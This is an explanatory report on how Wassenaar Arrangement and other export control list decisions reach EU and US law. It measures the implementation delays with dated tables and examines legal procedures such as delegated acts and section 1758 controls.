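# The delay between international control-list decisions and national law

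## How states agree on a control list, and why agreement is not yet law

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They cover weapons as well as dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, lasers, infrared cameras and computer chips. When an exporter applies, officials may weigh the destination, the buyer, the stated use and the sensitivity of the item, according to a guide to international export rules by the secretariat of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Whether a company must apply depends mostly on a control list, a long document that usually defines each item by technical parameters such as power, accuracy or speed.

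A control list that only one country applies does little good if the buyer can get the same machine from another country. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a study for the US Congress, gives this as one reason the United States has long sought common controls. The other is that exporters under strict rules lose sales to competitors under loose ones. Supplier states therefore draw up common lists in four export control regimes, informal groups that agree by consensus and leave enforcement to national law. The membership figures below come from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and are for 2019.

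| Regime | Founded | Field | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology | 48 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons | 43 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction | 35 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use technology | 42 |

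Some writers count five, because they treat the Zangger Committee, an older nuclear group, as a regime of its own.

Most list changes happen in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose dual-use list has more than 1,000 items. According to its *About Us* page, the Arrangement still has 42 members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Russia, Ukraine and every EU state except Cyprus, but not China. Its lists also reach non-members, since any government may copy them. Molnár (2026), speaking as head of the secretariat, called the lists a public good in *General Debate Statement*.

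*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) uses the Wassenaar Arrangement as one of five case studies for future AI agreements, and concludes from the five that such agreements may need structures that can adapt quickly. Wassenaar's own speed depends on how long its members take to agree, and then on how long each member takes to change its own law.

### What consensus commits a state to

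The plenary, the yearly meeting of all members, takes every decision by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a change. The objection need not concern the item itself. Evans reports in *Revising export control lists* (2014) that several states have vetoed all list changes in a given year to make a larger political point. More recently, the European Commission has referred to reports of Russia blocking controls on emerging technologies (National Law Review, *EU export control list update*, 2026). But American officials told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that consensus could also work in their favour, because it kept a regime from adopting proposals that the United States might oppose (*Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes*, 2002).

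The Wassenaar secretariat describes the resulting decisions as "politically binding", while GAO describes the regimes as voluntary and nonbinding. These descriptions are compatible because members have promised one another to control the listed items, but no treaty obliges them to, and the regimes can enforce the promise only through diplomatic pressure.

Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, a committee called CoCom, could block individual sales. In an example from Evans, a French firm that wanted to sell a controlled computer to China needed CoCom's approval as well as a licence from its own government. Wassenaar has no such power. Each member grants or refuses its own licences and implements the common lists "on the basis of national discretion", the arrangement's standard phrase.

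That discretion extends to timing. In 2002 GAO recommended that the regimes set guidelines for when members should bring changes into national law. At the time, only the Australia Group tried to find out whether its members had adopted the latest changes, and no regime recorded when they did. A member could fall years behind. Argentina joined Wassenaar in 1996, had still not adopted the control list in 1999, and brought dual-use controls into effect only in June 2000. For about four years, it had no domestic law to carry out the regime's main commitment.

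The Nuclear Suppliers Group's procedure allows governments to delay acting on changes to its control lists. The group publishes agreed changes on its website after each annual plenary, and every three years it sends a consolidated text to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues it officially (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Each government chooses whether to act after the website publication or the official one. The IAEA published the changes agreed in 2023, 2024 and 2025 together on 21 April 2026, so a government that waited for the official text could have taken more than two years to act on a 2023 decision while still following the group's procedure.

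Exporters are bound by national or EU law. A customs officer cannot demand a licence based on a text that diplomats approved in Vienna last week unless that law already contains the text or refers to it. Some countries' laws do refer to it. According to Evans, states that simply use the Wassenaar lists adopt a change instantly, while others need almost a year because they have to translate the text or fit it into a list with a different structure. The EU and the United States have to pass a new legal act each time.

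### A proposal's year in Wassenaar

A change can start with, for example, a licensing officer who sees companies misreading an entry, a defence ministry worried about a new technology, or a manufacturer whose foreign rivals sell the same product freely. Only a member state can submit the proposal. The form has thirteen headings, including the current text, the proposed text, the technical justification and availability abroad. Evans quotes a 2007 proposal on fibre lasers in which a member state argued that light, battery-powered models could serve as portable weapons for dazzling people. A state that wants to remove an item usually tries to show that the item fails one of the arrangement's criteria for control, for instance because buyers can get it from a country outside Wassenaar.

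States normally upload their proposals to a secure system in early March. Other governments then work out their positions, and the secretariat looks up earlier changes to the same entry and the reasons for them. States negotiate in the Experts Group. Some small members rarely send anyone, while the American, British and Russian delegations may bring ten people or more. National teams sometimes include company engineers. At their first session of the year, the experts settle the easy proposals and form technical working groups for harder ones. After two weeks, they poll the states on their positions.

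Over the summer, delegations meet informally and in pairs to find a parameter, and a value for it, that all of them can accept. The working groups report to the autumn session. Whatever the experts agree on there goes to the plenary in December, which has about two days for the budget, the policy papers and all the list changes. Most of the officials who decide at the plenary took no direct part in the technical talks, so the experts try hard to resolve political problems beforehand.

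According to Evans, the experts handle roughly 60 proposals a year, and discussion often takes six weeks. If they fail to agree on a proposal, they can drop it or carry it over. By an unwritten rule, a proposal may remain under discussion for three years, after which its sponsor has to withdraw and reformulate it.

This description is twelve years old and inconsistent about when the first meeting takes place. Evans places the formal expert sessions in March–April and September, with an informal one in June or July, but elsewhere puts the first meeting in June. Undated material from Expertise France, the French agency for technical cooperation, supports the earlier start, listing sessions with a vote in April and September and one without a vote in June. It also gives a higher figure of around 100 proposals a year, but that count includes editorial corrections, so the difference does not necessarily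 mean that the workload has grown.

The date of the plenary that ends each cycle is easier to check and has hardly changed. The plenary met on 30 November in 2023 (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2023), on 4–5 December in 2024 (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2024), and on 3–4 December in 2025 (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, 2025). The 2025 statement schedules the next meeting for December 2026.

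The annual cycle limits how fast the whole system can act. A government that spots a problem in May has missed the March upload and will ordinarily wait until December of the following year for a decision, even if nobody objects. By contrast, Evans notes that a state can add an item to its own national list within days.

### Measuring the delay

In a hypothetical case, a member state first proposes controls on a compact cooler for infrared cameras on 1 March 2030. The experts fail to agree that year and carry the proposal over, and the plenary adopts it on 1 December 2031. Country A's new rule takes effect on 1 March 2032 and Country B's on 1 December 2032.

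The decision lag is the time from the first proposal to the plenary's adoption. Here it is 21 months, and it is the same for every member. The implementation lag is the time from adoption to the day the matching national or EU rule takes effect, which is three months for Country A and twelve for Country B. The total lag is therefore 24 months for Country A and 33 for Country B.

Divergence is a difference between members' lists on the same date. Countries A and B diverge for the nine months from March to December 2032, when exporting a cooler requires a licence in one but not the other. From December 2031 to March 2032 they do not diverge, because neither controls the cooler yet, although both have yet to implement the decision they agreed to. Country C, which joined the consensus but then decided not to change its law, also diverges from A. Measuring how quickly states implement decisions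 will not capture this divergence, because C does not plan to implement this one. On any given day, delay and unwillingness produce the same difference between lists, and it can take years to tell which is the cause.

These definitions leave out any delay before a state makes a proposal, which is when the decision lag starts. Engineers may have known long before then that the technology mattered. The decision lag is also the harder lag to observe. Members keep their deliberations confidential, so an outsider can usually find the dates of a plenary and a regulation, but seldom when somebody first raised the matter.

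The closing date also needs some care, because a legal act can have different dates for adoption, publication and entry into force. In September 2026 the European Commission adopted the latest version of the EU list to match regime decisions of 2025, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reported. The act could not yet take effect, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had two months to object. The EU published it on 19 November, and it took effect the next day, according to the National Law Review.

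That makes the implementation lag 351 days for changes that the Wassenaar plenary agreed on 4 December 2025. Counting only to the Commission's adoption would give a figure about two months shorter, but exporters' obligations had not yet changed at that point. Every implementation lag below therefore runs from the last day of the plenary to the day the rule takes effect. Where a government spreads one plenary's decisions over several rules, each rule has its own lag.

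A single act can also implement decisions that have waited for different lengths of time. The same EU update included decisions of the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the regimes do not all meet in December. The Australia Group held its 2026 plenary on 8–12 June, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2026). If a government updates its list once a year, a change agreed in June will have waited about six months longer than one agreed the following December.

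### Late controls and late removals

When a plenary adds an item, a risk that all members have recognised can stay uncontrolled until they change their national laws. GAO warned that buyers seeking sensitive technology could concentrate on the members that were slowest to act. Many states can partly fill the gap with catch-all controls, which let them require a licence for an unlisted item if it might end up in a weapons programme. But states differ over what the authorities must prove. GAO found that some had to show that the exporter definitely knew of the weapons use, while in the United States suspicion was enough.

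Plenaries also remove items from the list, and an obsolete control then stays in force until national law changes. In December 2025 the Wassenaar Arrangement removed entries for certain temperature sensors and for underwater vision and light systems, having concluded that they no longer had military significance. A manufacturer in a country that has not yet changed its law must still apply for licences to sell them, and can lose sales to a competitor elsewhere who may already ship freely. When a plenary adds a control instead, firms in a slow country can gain sales until the law changes.

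Most proposals do neither outright, but modify an existing entry, often by raising or lowering a number. Because of the delay, the experts have to pick a value in autumn that will still make sense when the last national rule takes effect, perhaps a year or more later. Evans observes that this is manageable in some categories but causes many difficulties in those where technology advances by generations within a few years.

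## What the law requires before a change takes effect

In both the European Union and the United States, most of the delay comes before any legal waiting period begins. After a plenary, the European Commission has to amend a regulation and then wait for the two-month objection period to end. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that keeps the American list, only has to publish a rule, which can take effect the same day. The American legal requirements take much less time to meet, but exporters in the United States still waited almost 16 months for most of the changes that the December 2019 plenary approved.

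### How the EU amends its list

The common EU list is Annex I to *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), usually known as the Dual-Use Regulation. The regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, so a change to the annex binds exporters without any new national law.

Until 2014, changing the annex took a full legislative act. Parliament and the Council then gave that task to the Commission in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 599/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). In the preamble, they warned that delays in updating the list could harm security, non-proliferation and exporters' business. They also argued for an accelerated procedure because the changes were technical and had to match what the regimes had already decided. In a joint statement attached to the regulation, the three institutions called it "essential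 to streamline the process for updating the control lists".

The accelerated procedure is the delegated act, an EU rule that the Commission adopts under powers given by a law and that Parliament or the Council can block. The 2021 regulation kept this procedure. Under Article 17, the Commission may amend Annex I only in line with commitments that the member states or the EU have accepted in the regimes or by treaty. It cannot add an item before such a commitment exists, even if its own officials think the item is dangerous.

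Under Article 18, the Commission first consults experts from every member state. Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as those experts and can send their own people to the meetings. The Commission then adopts the act and notifies both institutions, which have two months to object. Either can block the act by objecting or extend the period by two months. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, it need not wait for the period to end. The EU then publishes the act in its Official Journal, and the act takes effect on the date it specifies.

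Parliament and the Council can revoke the Commission's power at any time. Otherwise it runs for five years from 9 September 2021 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes renewal at least three months before the end. The Commission had to report on its use of the power by December 2025, but its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) is dated 24 July 2026, about six weeks after the last day for opposing renewal. The late report seems to have had no consequences, since the Commission adopted the next list update that September.

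### Where the time went in 2025

The 2025 update is a good case for measuring the delay because most of its steps have public dates. The memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) gives the early dates, and the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* gives the last two. The count starts at the end of the Wassenaar plenary whose decisions the update carried out.

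| Date | Step | Days since the previous step | Time fixed by the regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | Wassenaar plenary ends | – | – |
| 23 May 2025 | Member states tell the Commission that all have accepted further commitments | 169 | None |
| 5 June 2025 | Commission sends the documents to Parliament and the Council | 13 | None |
| 12 June 2025 | Commission consults the expert group | 7 | None |
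| 8 September 2025 | Commission adopts the act | 88 | None |
| 14 November 2025 | EU publishes the act | 67 | Two months |
| 15 November 2025 | Act takes effect | 1 | None |

The whole process took 345 days. If the Commission notified the act on the day it adopted it, the two-month objection period took 61 days (18%), and publication and entry into force took another seven (2%). The other 277 days (80%) passed before the Commission adopted the act, and the regulation sets no time limit for that stage.

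The Commission spent part of those 277 days waiting for the member states rather than preparing the act. According to its memorandum, the regimes made few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour had made agreement difficult. The member states therefore committed to controlling some further items that the regimes had not adopted, and the Commission put these into the same act. These items had no plenary decision to count from, so the sensible starting date for them is 23 May. Counted from then, the process took 176 days, and the objection period made up 35% of that.

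Nothing in Articles 17 or 18 prevented the Commission from adopting the few changes from the December plenary separately. If it had consulted the experts in January and adopted those changes on 31 January, they would have applied from 9 April, seven months earlier than they did, assuming the same 68 days from adoption to entry into force.

The experience of 2026 suggests that an earlier notice from the member states might not have helped. That year, the National Law Review reported, the states sent their notice of further commitments on 15 April, more than five weeks earlier than in 2025. The Commission still did not adopt the update until 14 September. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2019) lists the updates from 2014 to 2018, and the 2026 report lists those from late 2021 to 2025. Ten of these eleven updates also date from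 September or October, and the other dates from February 2023.

The amount of work varied far more than the month of adoption did. The 2018 act contained over 200 changes, many of them editorial, and the Commission adopted it on 10 October. The 2025 act contained few changes from the international regimes, though it had a batch of additions from the member states, and the Commission adopted it on 8 September. The Commission seems to follow an annual calendar, and there may be good reasons for this. It replaces the whole annex each time so that authorities and companies can refer to it more easily, and recent versions have filled about 250 pages of the Official Journal. Several regimes contribute changes, and exporters may prefer one new edition a year to four. But the Commission could change the calendar without amending the law.

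The stage after adoption varies less in length. For the six list updates in the 2026 report, the time from adoption to publication ranged from 63 to 91 days. None took less than two months, so early clearance by Parliament and the Council, which the law allows, does not appear to have sped up any of them. There is also no sign that either institution used its right to extend the period to four months.

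### Urgent additions

Article 19 of the regulation contains an urgency procedure. A delegated act adopted under it takes effect without delay and applies unless Parliament or the Council objects, in which case the Commission must repeal it. The Commission cannot use this procedure to add items to Annex I, because Article 17 allows it only for removing a country from the Union general export authorisations. These are standing permissions to ship certain items to certain destinations without an individual licence.

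The Commission used it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/699* (2022) removed Russia from three general authorisations. The Commission adopted the regulation on 3 May 2022, the EU published it on 4 May, and it took effect on 5 May. These stages took two days, compared with 68 for the 2025 list update.

In 2014 lawmakers justified the urgency procedure by arguing that continued use of a general authorisation after the risk had risen could do imminent harm to security. The argument seems to apply equally to an unlisted machine that a foreign weapons programme is trying to buy. The legal effect is also similar, because an exporter who loses a general authorisation can still apply for another kind of licence, as can an exporter whose product is added to Annex I. In practice, though, a new entry usually covers every destination outside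 the EU and comes with a technical definition that companies have to interpret. That may justify some notice, but it is a weak reason for having no urgent procedure.

Governments have other ways to act quickly. They can use catch-all controls, and the Council can impose sanctions on a particular country. For example, the Council restricted dual-use exports to Russia on 25 February 2022, a day after the invasion of Ukraine began. A member state can also put an item on its own national list under Article 9, and other member states can then require licences based on that list under Article 10. The Commission publishes a compilation of the national lists so that member states can see what others have listed, most recently in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Because Article 10 is optional, a product can need a licence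 in one member state but not in another.

Extending the urgency procedure to additions would require amending the regulation itself. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reported a 12-week public consultation, closing on 15 October, on whether the regulation remained fit for purpose. The consultation was an opportunity to request such an amendment.

### An American rule

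The United States keeps its dual-use items on the Commerce Control List. To change a regulation, most federal agencies must publish a proposal, invite and consider comments, and then normally wait 30 days after publishing the final rule before enforcing it. The U.S. Code's *Sec. 4821* (2024) exempts export controls from these requirements and from the usual provisions for court review. The President must still tell one committee in each house of Congress about a proposed amendment in advance and explain its purpose, but the law sets no minimum notice period.

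BIS could therefore implement a plenary decision within days if it had a text ready and the rest of the government agreed. The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) issued for the 2019 plenary took effect on the day of publication, 29 March 2021. In that rule, BIS wrote that Wassenaar members should implement list changes "as soon as possible after approval". Neither that standard nor the American statute specifies a number of days.

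The 2021 rule, which revised 22 entries, illustrates what the drafting involves. Some changes were tiny, such as exempting shotguns used to slaughter domestic animals. Others needed more thought because the American list has its own codes and defined terms, and is connected to exceptions and reporting duties that exist only in US law. When Wassenaar allowed foreign equivalents to an American body-armour standard, for example, BIS had to add a new defined term to several entries and to the regulations' general definitions. The rule also dropped some American reporting requirements for encryption products, which was a separate matter of domestic policy.

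The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised a performance limit for computers, as the plenary had agreed, and also changed licensing provisions that the plenary had not discussed. A 1997 law also required the President to report to Congress on changes to computer limits. The President sent the report on 1 June 2016, and BIS published the rule on 20 September.

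Other departments also have to agree before BIS publishes. Interagency review normally involves State, Defense and Energy, which have their own views on how strict a control should be, and the White House budget office examines rules that it considers significant. Because BIS need not publish a proposal, there are few dated public steps between the plenary and the final rule, so an outsider cannot tell how long each stage takes, although this is possible for the EU. Priority does seem to matter. BIS took certain emerging technologies out of the 2019 package and published those controls in October 2020, about five months before the rest.

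### Controlling first and proposing afterwards

For emerging technologies, American law also lets the government impose a control before any regime has agreed to it. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires a continuing interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to U.S. national security and not covered by existing controls. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether a control would hold back American research, and whether it would do much to stop the technology from spreading.

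Congress requires a period of public notice and comment in the process for deciding which new technologies to control, but it exempted ordinary list changes from this requirement. The difference makes some sense, because a Wassenaar change has already been through a year or more of technical argument among dozens of governments and their industry advisers, while a unilateral American control has not. The Commerce Department can also impose interim controls, for example by telling a particular company that it now needs a licence.

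The Secretary of State must then propose each identified technology to the relevant regime. If the regime has not added it within three years of the proposal, the responsible agency may decide whether national security still justifies controlling it unilaterally. The control does not lapse after three years, and the law provides only that the agency "may" make this determination.

Lawyers at Akin Gump regard section 1758 as essentially writing an earlier regulatory practice into statute. The firm's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* describes how, in 2012, BIS created a series of entries, known as 0Y521, for items that gave the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or that it wanted to control for foreign policy reasons. The government had to work towards making such a control multilateral within three years.

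Three years is also Wassenaar's unwritten limit for discussing a proposal. A proposal uploaded in March 2027 could therefore be adopted at the plenary in December 2027, 2028 or 2029. Section 1758 lets the United States avoid the decision lag for its own exporters, but its controls then differ from the Wassenaar list immediately, and might do so permanently.

### Adopting a list by reference, or copying a neighbour's

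A dynamic reference is a clause in national law that adopts an international list and any later changes to it, so that those changes apply without a new national act. For example, a law might define controlled goods as "those on the Wassenaar dual-use list, as amended". The implementation lag would then be zero, as in the states Evans describes, or the number of days the clause specified.

The EU treats its own list this way, though not the regimes' lists. Its sanctions on Russia ban exports of dual-use goods, which they define by reference to Annex I. When the 2026 annex took effect on 20 November, the ban covered the new entries the same day, as the National Law Review explained, and the Council did not have to amend the sanctions. But removing an item from Annex I does not by itself permit its sale to Russia, because the item may still be on a separate list within the sanctions.

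A clause that names one document can go out of date and need amending, even if the list it refers to continues under another number. For example, the EU's sanctions on Iran cited Annex I of the 2009 dual-use regulation, which the EU replaced in 2021. A later EU regulation amended the sanctions to reflect this.

The more serious objection is democratic. Breaking an export control can be a crime, and with a dynamic reference the definition of that crime changes whenever diplomats agree in Vienna. A member state has some protection because its government can veto any change at the plenary, but its parliament cannot. A non-member that refers to the list has no veto, though it can repeal the clause.

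Other countries copy the EU's list by a separate act. Norway belongs to the same regimes as the EU states and could work directly from Wassenaar's text, but it reproduces Annex I as List II of its own export control regulation, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq (2026). Norway therefore updates its controls after the EU does. It also adopts the EU's choices, including the items that the member states agreed to control without a regime decision. The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, also followed the 2025 update. Another Mondaq article reports that ministers laid the necessary regulations before Parliament on 17 November 2025, two days after the EU list took effect, and that the regulations were due to apply from 16 December.

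Copying the EU list saves a small administration a lot of technical drafting and gives companies that trade across Europe one list to learn. If the Commission updated the list sooner, controls would also take effect sooner in the non-EU countries that copy it.

### Is the national step worth the time?

Defenders of a second, national process can point to scrutiny, translation and guidance for exporters, and the European record supports some of these reasons more than others. The process can still look like a formality if the regimes' experts have already spent a year on the text.

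Of the steps required before a change takes effect, scrutiny has had the least visible effect. None of the eleven list updates in the Commission's two reports was blocked by an objection. Parliament and the Council can only let through or block an act as a whole, so blocking one doubtful entry would delay all the others, and a successful objection could put member states at odds with commitments they had already made in a regime. The possibility of a veto may still make the Commission more careful. Scrutiny also matters more for additions that no regime has adopted, because those have not had to overcome the objections of 42 governments. Governments also tend to be in the greatest hurry to make these additions.

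Parliament and the Council can begin their scrutiny before the Commission adopts an act. In 2025 they had the documents on 5 June, 95 days before adoption. In May 2018, almost five months before adoption, observers from Parliament attended a session where national experts presented the main changes. Both institutions could do much of their examination during those months. If they had no concerns, they could give early clearance under Article 18 and save most of the two-month scrutiny period.

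The European Commission must publish the annex in all of the EU's official languages, and a translation mistake can change what a company may export. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 26.6.2026* (2026) corrected eight language versions. The Hungarian, Lithuanian, Slovak and Swedish texts had contained a faulty definition of a nuclear reactor since the update that the Commission adopted in October 2021. Several versions of the 2025 list had errors about a vacuum characteristic or a type of metal, and the Swedish one also had the wrong type of filter. According to the Commission, these errors affected the substance of the entries.

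The reactor error lasted more than four years because nobody caught it or nobody corrected it, so it is not good evidence that translators need more time. Translators could start on the regime changes in December, when the plenary has settled the wording, without waiting for the rest of the annual update. The American case is also evidence against blaming translation for the delay, since BIS publishes in English, the language in which Wassenaar drafts its lists, and still took almost 16 months.

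The case for giving exporters time is better, because firms have to compare thousands of products with the new text, retrain staff and sometimes apply for licences before the next shipment. The Commission provides a change note explaining the technical amendments. Yet the EU gives companies only one day between publication and entry into force, and BIS gave exporters none in March 2021. In practice, European firms get their warning during the objection period, when they can read the adopted act while Parliament and the Council consider it. The Mondaq article on Norway advised companies to use those weeks to review how they classified their products.

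The two months are useful even when nobody objects, because they give companies notice of the final text. A government that abolished them would probably want to replace them with some notice period. The months before adoption do not provide this notice, because companies cannot yet rely on a final text. New controls need more notice than relaxations, because a firm that overlooks a new control may break the law, rather than just apply for a licence it no longer needs.

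## How long adoption has taken, measured from official dates

Since the end of 2014, the EU has taken between 11 and 13 months to adopt each year's Wassenaar changes. In the United States, BIS used to take between 6 and 11 months, but it took 21 months to adopt most of the decisions of December 2018. In September 2025, it was still planning its rule to implement the decisions of the November 2023 plenary.

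### What GAO found in 2002

GAO made an early attempt to measure these delays in its 2002 audit of the regimes. Its staff read the regulations of the United States, Japan and the EU to see how long the most recent regime changes had taken to appear in them. For Wassenaar, these were the changes of December 2000.

The EU, which then had 15 members, adopted the changes from the Wassenaar Arrangement's December 2000 plenary in March 2001, three months later. The United States adopted them in three rules. The first, on 9 April 2001, revised the controls on microprocessors, graphics accelerators and external interconnects. The second, on 3 January 2002, revised those on eight further categories of items, and the third, on 8 March 2002, revised those on computers, 15 months after the plenary. Japan adopted the changes from all the regimes within six months, while the EU took up to a year to adopt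 those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Commerce Department officials told GAO that the American process was more thorough. They said some other members copied the regimes' wording verbatim, while American rules also explained the purpose of a change and its effect on exporters. Writing these explanations probably accounts for some of the delay, but it can hardly account for the 11 months between the first of the three rules, which appeared after only four months, and the last.

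The audit's sample was small, covering one year's changes in three jurisdictions. Its summary also slightly understates the longest delay, saying that some members take "as much as 1 year" when its own American example took 15 months. GAO recommended that the regimes track when each member adopts a change and share the dates with all members. The State Department promised to give the recommendations due regard, but said that the audit had revealed no shortcomings of nonproliferation significance.

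### The European Union

For later years, the dates have to come from official journals. The lags below are in whole months. There is no row for 2020 because the pandemic prevented that year's Wassenaar plenary.

| Wassenaar plenary | EU regulation | Took effect | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | 388/2012 | 15 June 2012 | 30 |
| December 2010 | 388/2012 | 15 June 2012 | 18 |
| December 2011 | 1382/2014 | 31 December 2014 | 37 |
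| December 2012 | 1382/2014 | 31 December 2014 | 25 |
| December 2013 | 1382/2014 | 31 December 2014 | 13 |
| December 2014 | 2015/2420 | 25 December 2015 | 13 |
| December 2015 | 2016/1969 | 16 November 2016 | 11 |
| December 2016 | 2017/2268 | 16 December 2017 | 12 |
| December 2017 | 2018/1922 | 15 December 2018 | 12 |
| December 2018 | 2019/2199 | 31 December 2019 | 13 |
| December 2019 | 2020/1749 | 15 December 2020 | 12 |
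| December 2021 | 2023/66 | 12 January 2023 | 13 |
| December 2022 | 2023/2616 | 16 December 2023 | 12 |
| November 2023 | 2024/2547 | 8 November 2024 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 2025/2003 | 15 November 2025 | 11 |
| December 2025 | 2026/2288 | 20 November 2026 | 12 |

The median lag over all 16 plenaries is 12.5 months, and the range is 11 to 37 months. For the 12 plenaries from 2013 onwards, the median is 12 months. The three most recent acts took 344, 345 and 351 days, so the difference between 11 and 12 months in the last rows is only due to rounding.

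The long lags at the top date from the years when a change to Annex I needed full legislation. The Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament an equal say over trade law from December 2009, so both Parliament and the Council had to approve every change to the list. Parltrack, a database that follows legislation through Parliament, gives the dates for Regulation 388/2012 on its page *Dual-use items*.

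The Commission proposed the regulation on 27 September 2010, almost ten months after the plenary whose decisions it was meant to carry out. Parliament's trade committee appointed a member to lead the work in January 2011 and voted in June. The full Parliament approved the proposal without amendment on 13 September 2011, by 518 votes to 21 with 71 abstentions. This approval came 351 days after the proposal, as long as the entire 2026 update took from plenary to entry into force.

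By then the regimes had agreed on another year of changes. The Council added the 2010 changes to its own version of the text in February 2012, so Parliament had to vote again. It accepted the new version, also without amendment, on 29 March. The two institutions signed the regulation in April, the EU published it on 16 May, and it took effect 30 days later. The legislation took 627 days from proposal to entry into force.

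Adding the 2010 changes probably delayed the 2009 changes by a few months, because the Council could otherwise have accepted what Parliament had already approved. But if the Council had not added them, the 2010 changes might have waited four years, because the next update did not take effect until the end of 2014. The decisions of December 2011 came too late for the 2012 regulation and had to wait for the first delegated act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 1382/2014*, which the European Commission adopted on 22 October 2014. Their lag of 37 months is the longest in the table, although most accounts of the old procedure would lead readers to expect the longest lag in the 2012 regulation.

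Delegated acts cut the time needed after the Commission had finished its text from 627 days for the 2012 regulation to 68 for the 2025 update. The time between the plenary and the finished text has hardly changed. The Commission took almost ten months to produce its proposal in 2010 and about nine months to adopt the update in 2025.

Drafting does not seem to need nine months. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026), an entry in its register of EU documents, records a working document of that title dated 25 January 2026, 52 days after the Wassenaar plenary and two days before a Council working party met to discuss dual-use goods. A revised version followed on 16 April, the day after the member states gave notice of their further commitments. The Commission adopted the update 151 days later, and it took effect in late November. The title does not show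 how complete the January draft was, and officials may have rewritten much of it during the summer.

The Commission has adopted an update outside its autumn schedule once, on 23 February 2023, six weeks after the previous update took effect. It added marine toxins, which Agence Europe described as substances that can be synthesised and used as biological weapons. The EU published the update in May. An extra update is therefore feasible, at least when the additions are few and the Commission considers them important.

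### The United States

BIS usually makes its Wassenaar rules effective on the day it publishes them. When it has split a plenary's decisions between two rules, the table gives both.

| Wassenaar plenary | First or only rule | Lag (months) | Rule for the remaining changes | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | 2 July 2012 | 7 | – | – |
| December 2012 | 20 June 2013 | 6 | – | – |
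| December 2013 | 4 August 2014 | 8 | – | – |
| December 2014 | 21 May 2015 | 6 | – | – |
| December 2015 | 20 September 2016 | 10 | – | – |
| December 2016 | 15 August 2017 | 8 | – | – |
| December 2017 | 24 October 2018 | 11 | – | – |
| December 2018 | 23 May 2019 | 6 | 11 September 2020 | 21 |
| December 2019 | 5 October 2020 | 10 | 29 March 2021 | 16 |
| December 2021 | 15 August 2022 | 8 | 24 February 2023 | 14 |
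| December 2022 | 18 October 2023 | 11 | – | – |
| November 2023 | Still planned in September 2025 | Over 21 | – | – |
| December 2024 | No sign of a rule by mid-2026 | – | – | – |
| December 2025 | No sign of a rule by mid-2026 | – | – | – |

The 2013 row leaves out the controls on surveillance software, which BIS took about eight years to adopt. Excluding those controls, the median time to the first rule for the 11 plenaries from 2011 to 2022 is 8 months, with a range of 6 to 11. The median time to the last rule is 10 months, with a range of 6 to 21.

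These medians cover only decisions that BIS has carried out, so they make the United States look faster than it has been. Including the unfinished cases would not change them much. If the 2023 and 2024 decisions were both still unfinished at the end of June 2026, the median time to the last rule would rise from 10 months to 11.

After the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS began to separate a few emerging technologies from some packages and deal with them first. BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) covered four from the 2021 plenary. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Updated to Reflect Multilateral Regime Changes*, a law firm's summary, identifies them as gallium oxide and diamond for a new class of semiconductors, software for designing chips with a particular transistor structure, and a combustion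 technology for gas turbines.

These selected items moved no faster than an ordinary package used to. From 2011 to 2017, BIS normally published everything in one rule, with a median lag of 8 months. The priority rules for 2018, 2019 and 2021 took 6, 10 and 8 months, also a median of 8, while the rest of each package took 21, 16 and 14 months. BIS seems to have kept its old speed for the items it cared about most and taken longer over the rest. The pandemic probably contributed to the delays in 2020, but it cannot explain why the rest of the 2018 package was still unpublished in February 2020.

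Part of the delay in the second US rule for the 2021 Wassenaar plenary came after its text was ready. The White House budget office approved the rule on 19 October 2022, according to *OMB Approves BIS 2021 Wassenaar Final Rule* (2022), a post on the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News. BIS published the rule, *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), 128 days later, and some of its provisions took effect only on 14 March 2023.

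That wait seems to have been unusual. BIS docket numbers from these years appear to begin with a date, and the delayed rule's number begins with 221019, which matches the day the budget office approved it, 19 October 2022. If the other numbers work the same way, the rule on four technologies waited 13 days for publication and BIS's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) waited 19. No public document explains the 128-day wait. BIS had issued sweeping controls on chip exports to China earlier that October, and work on those may have occupied the same staff.

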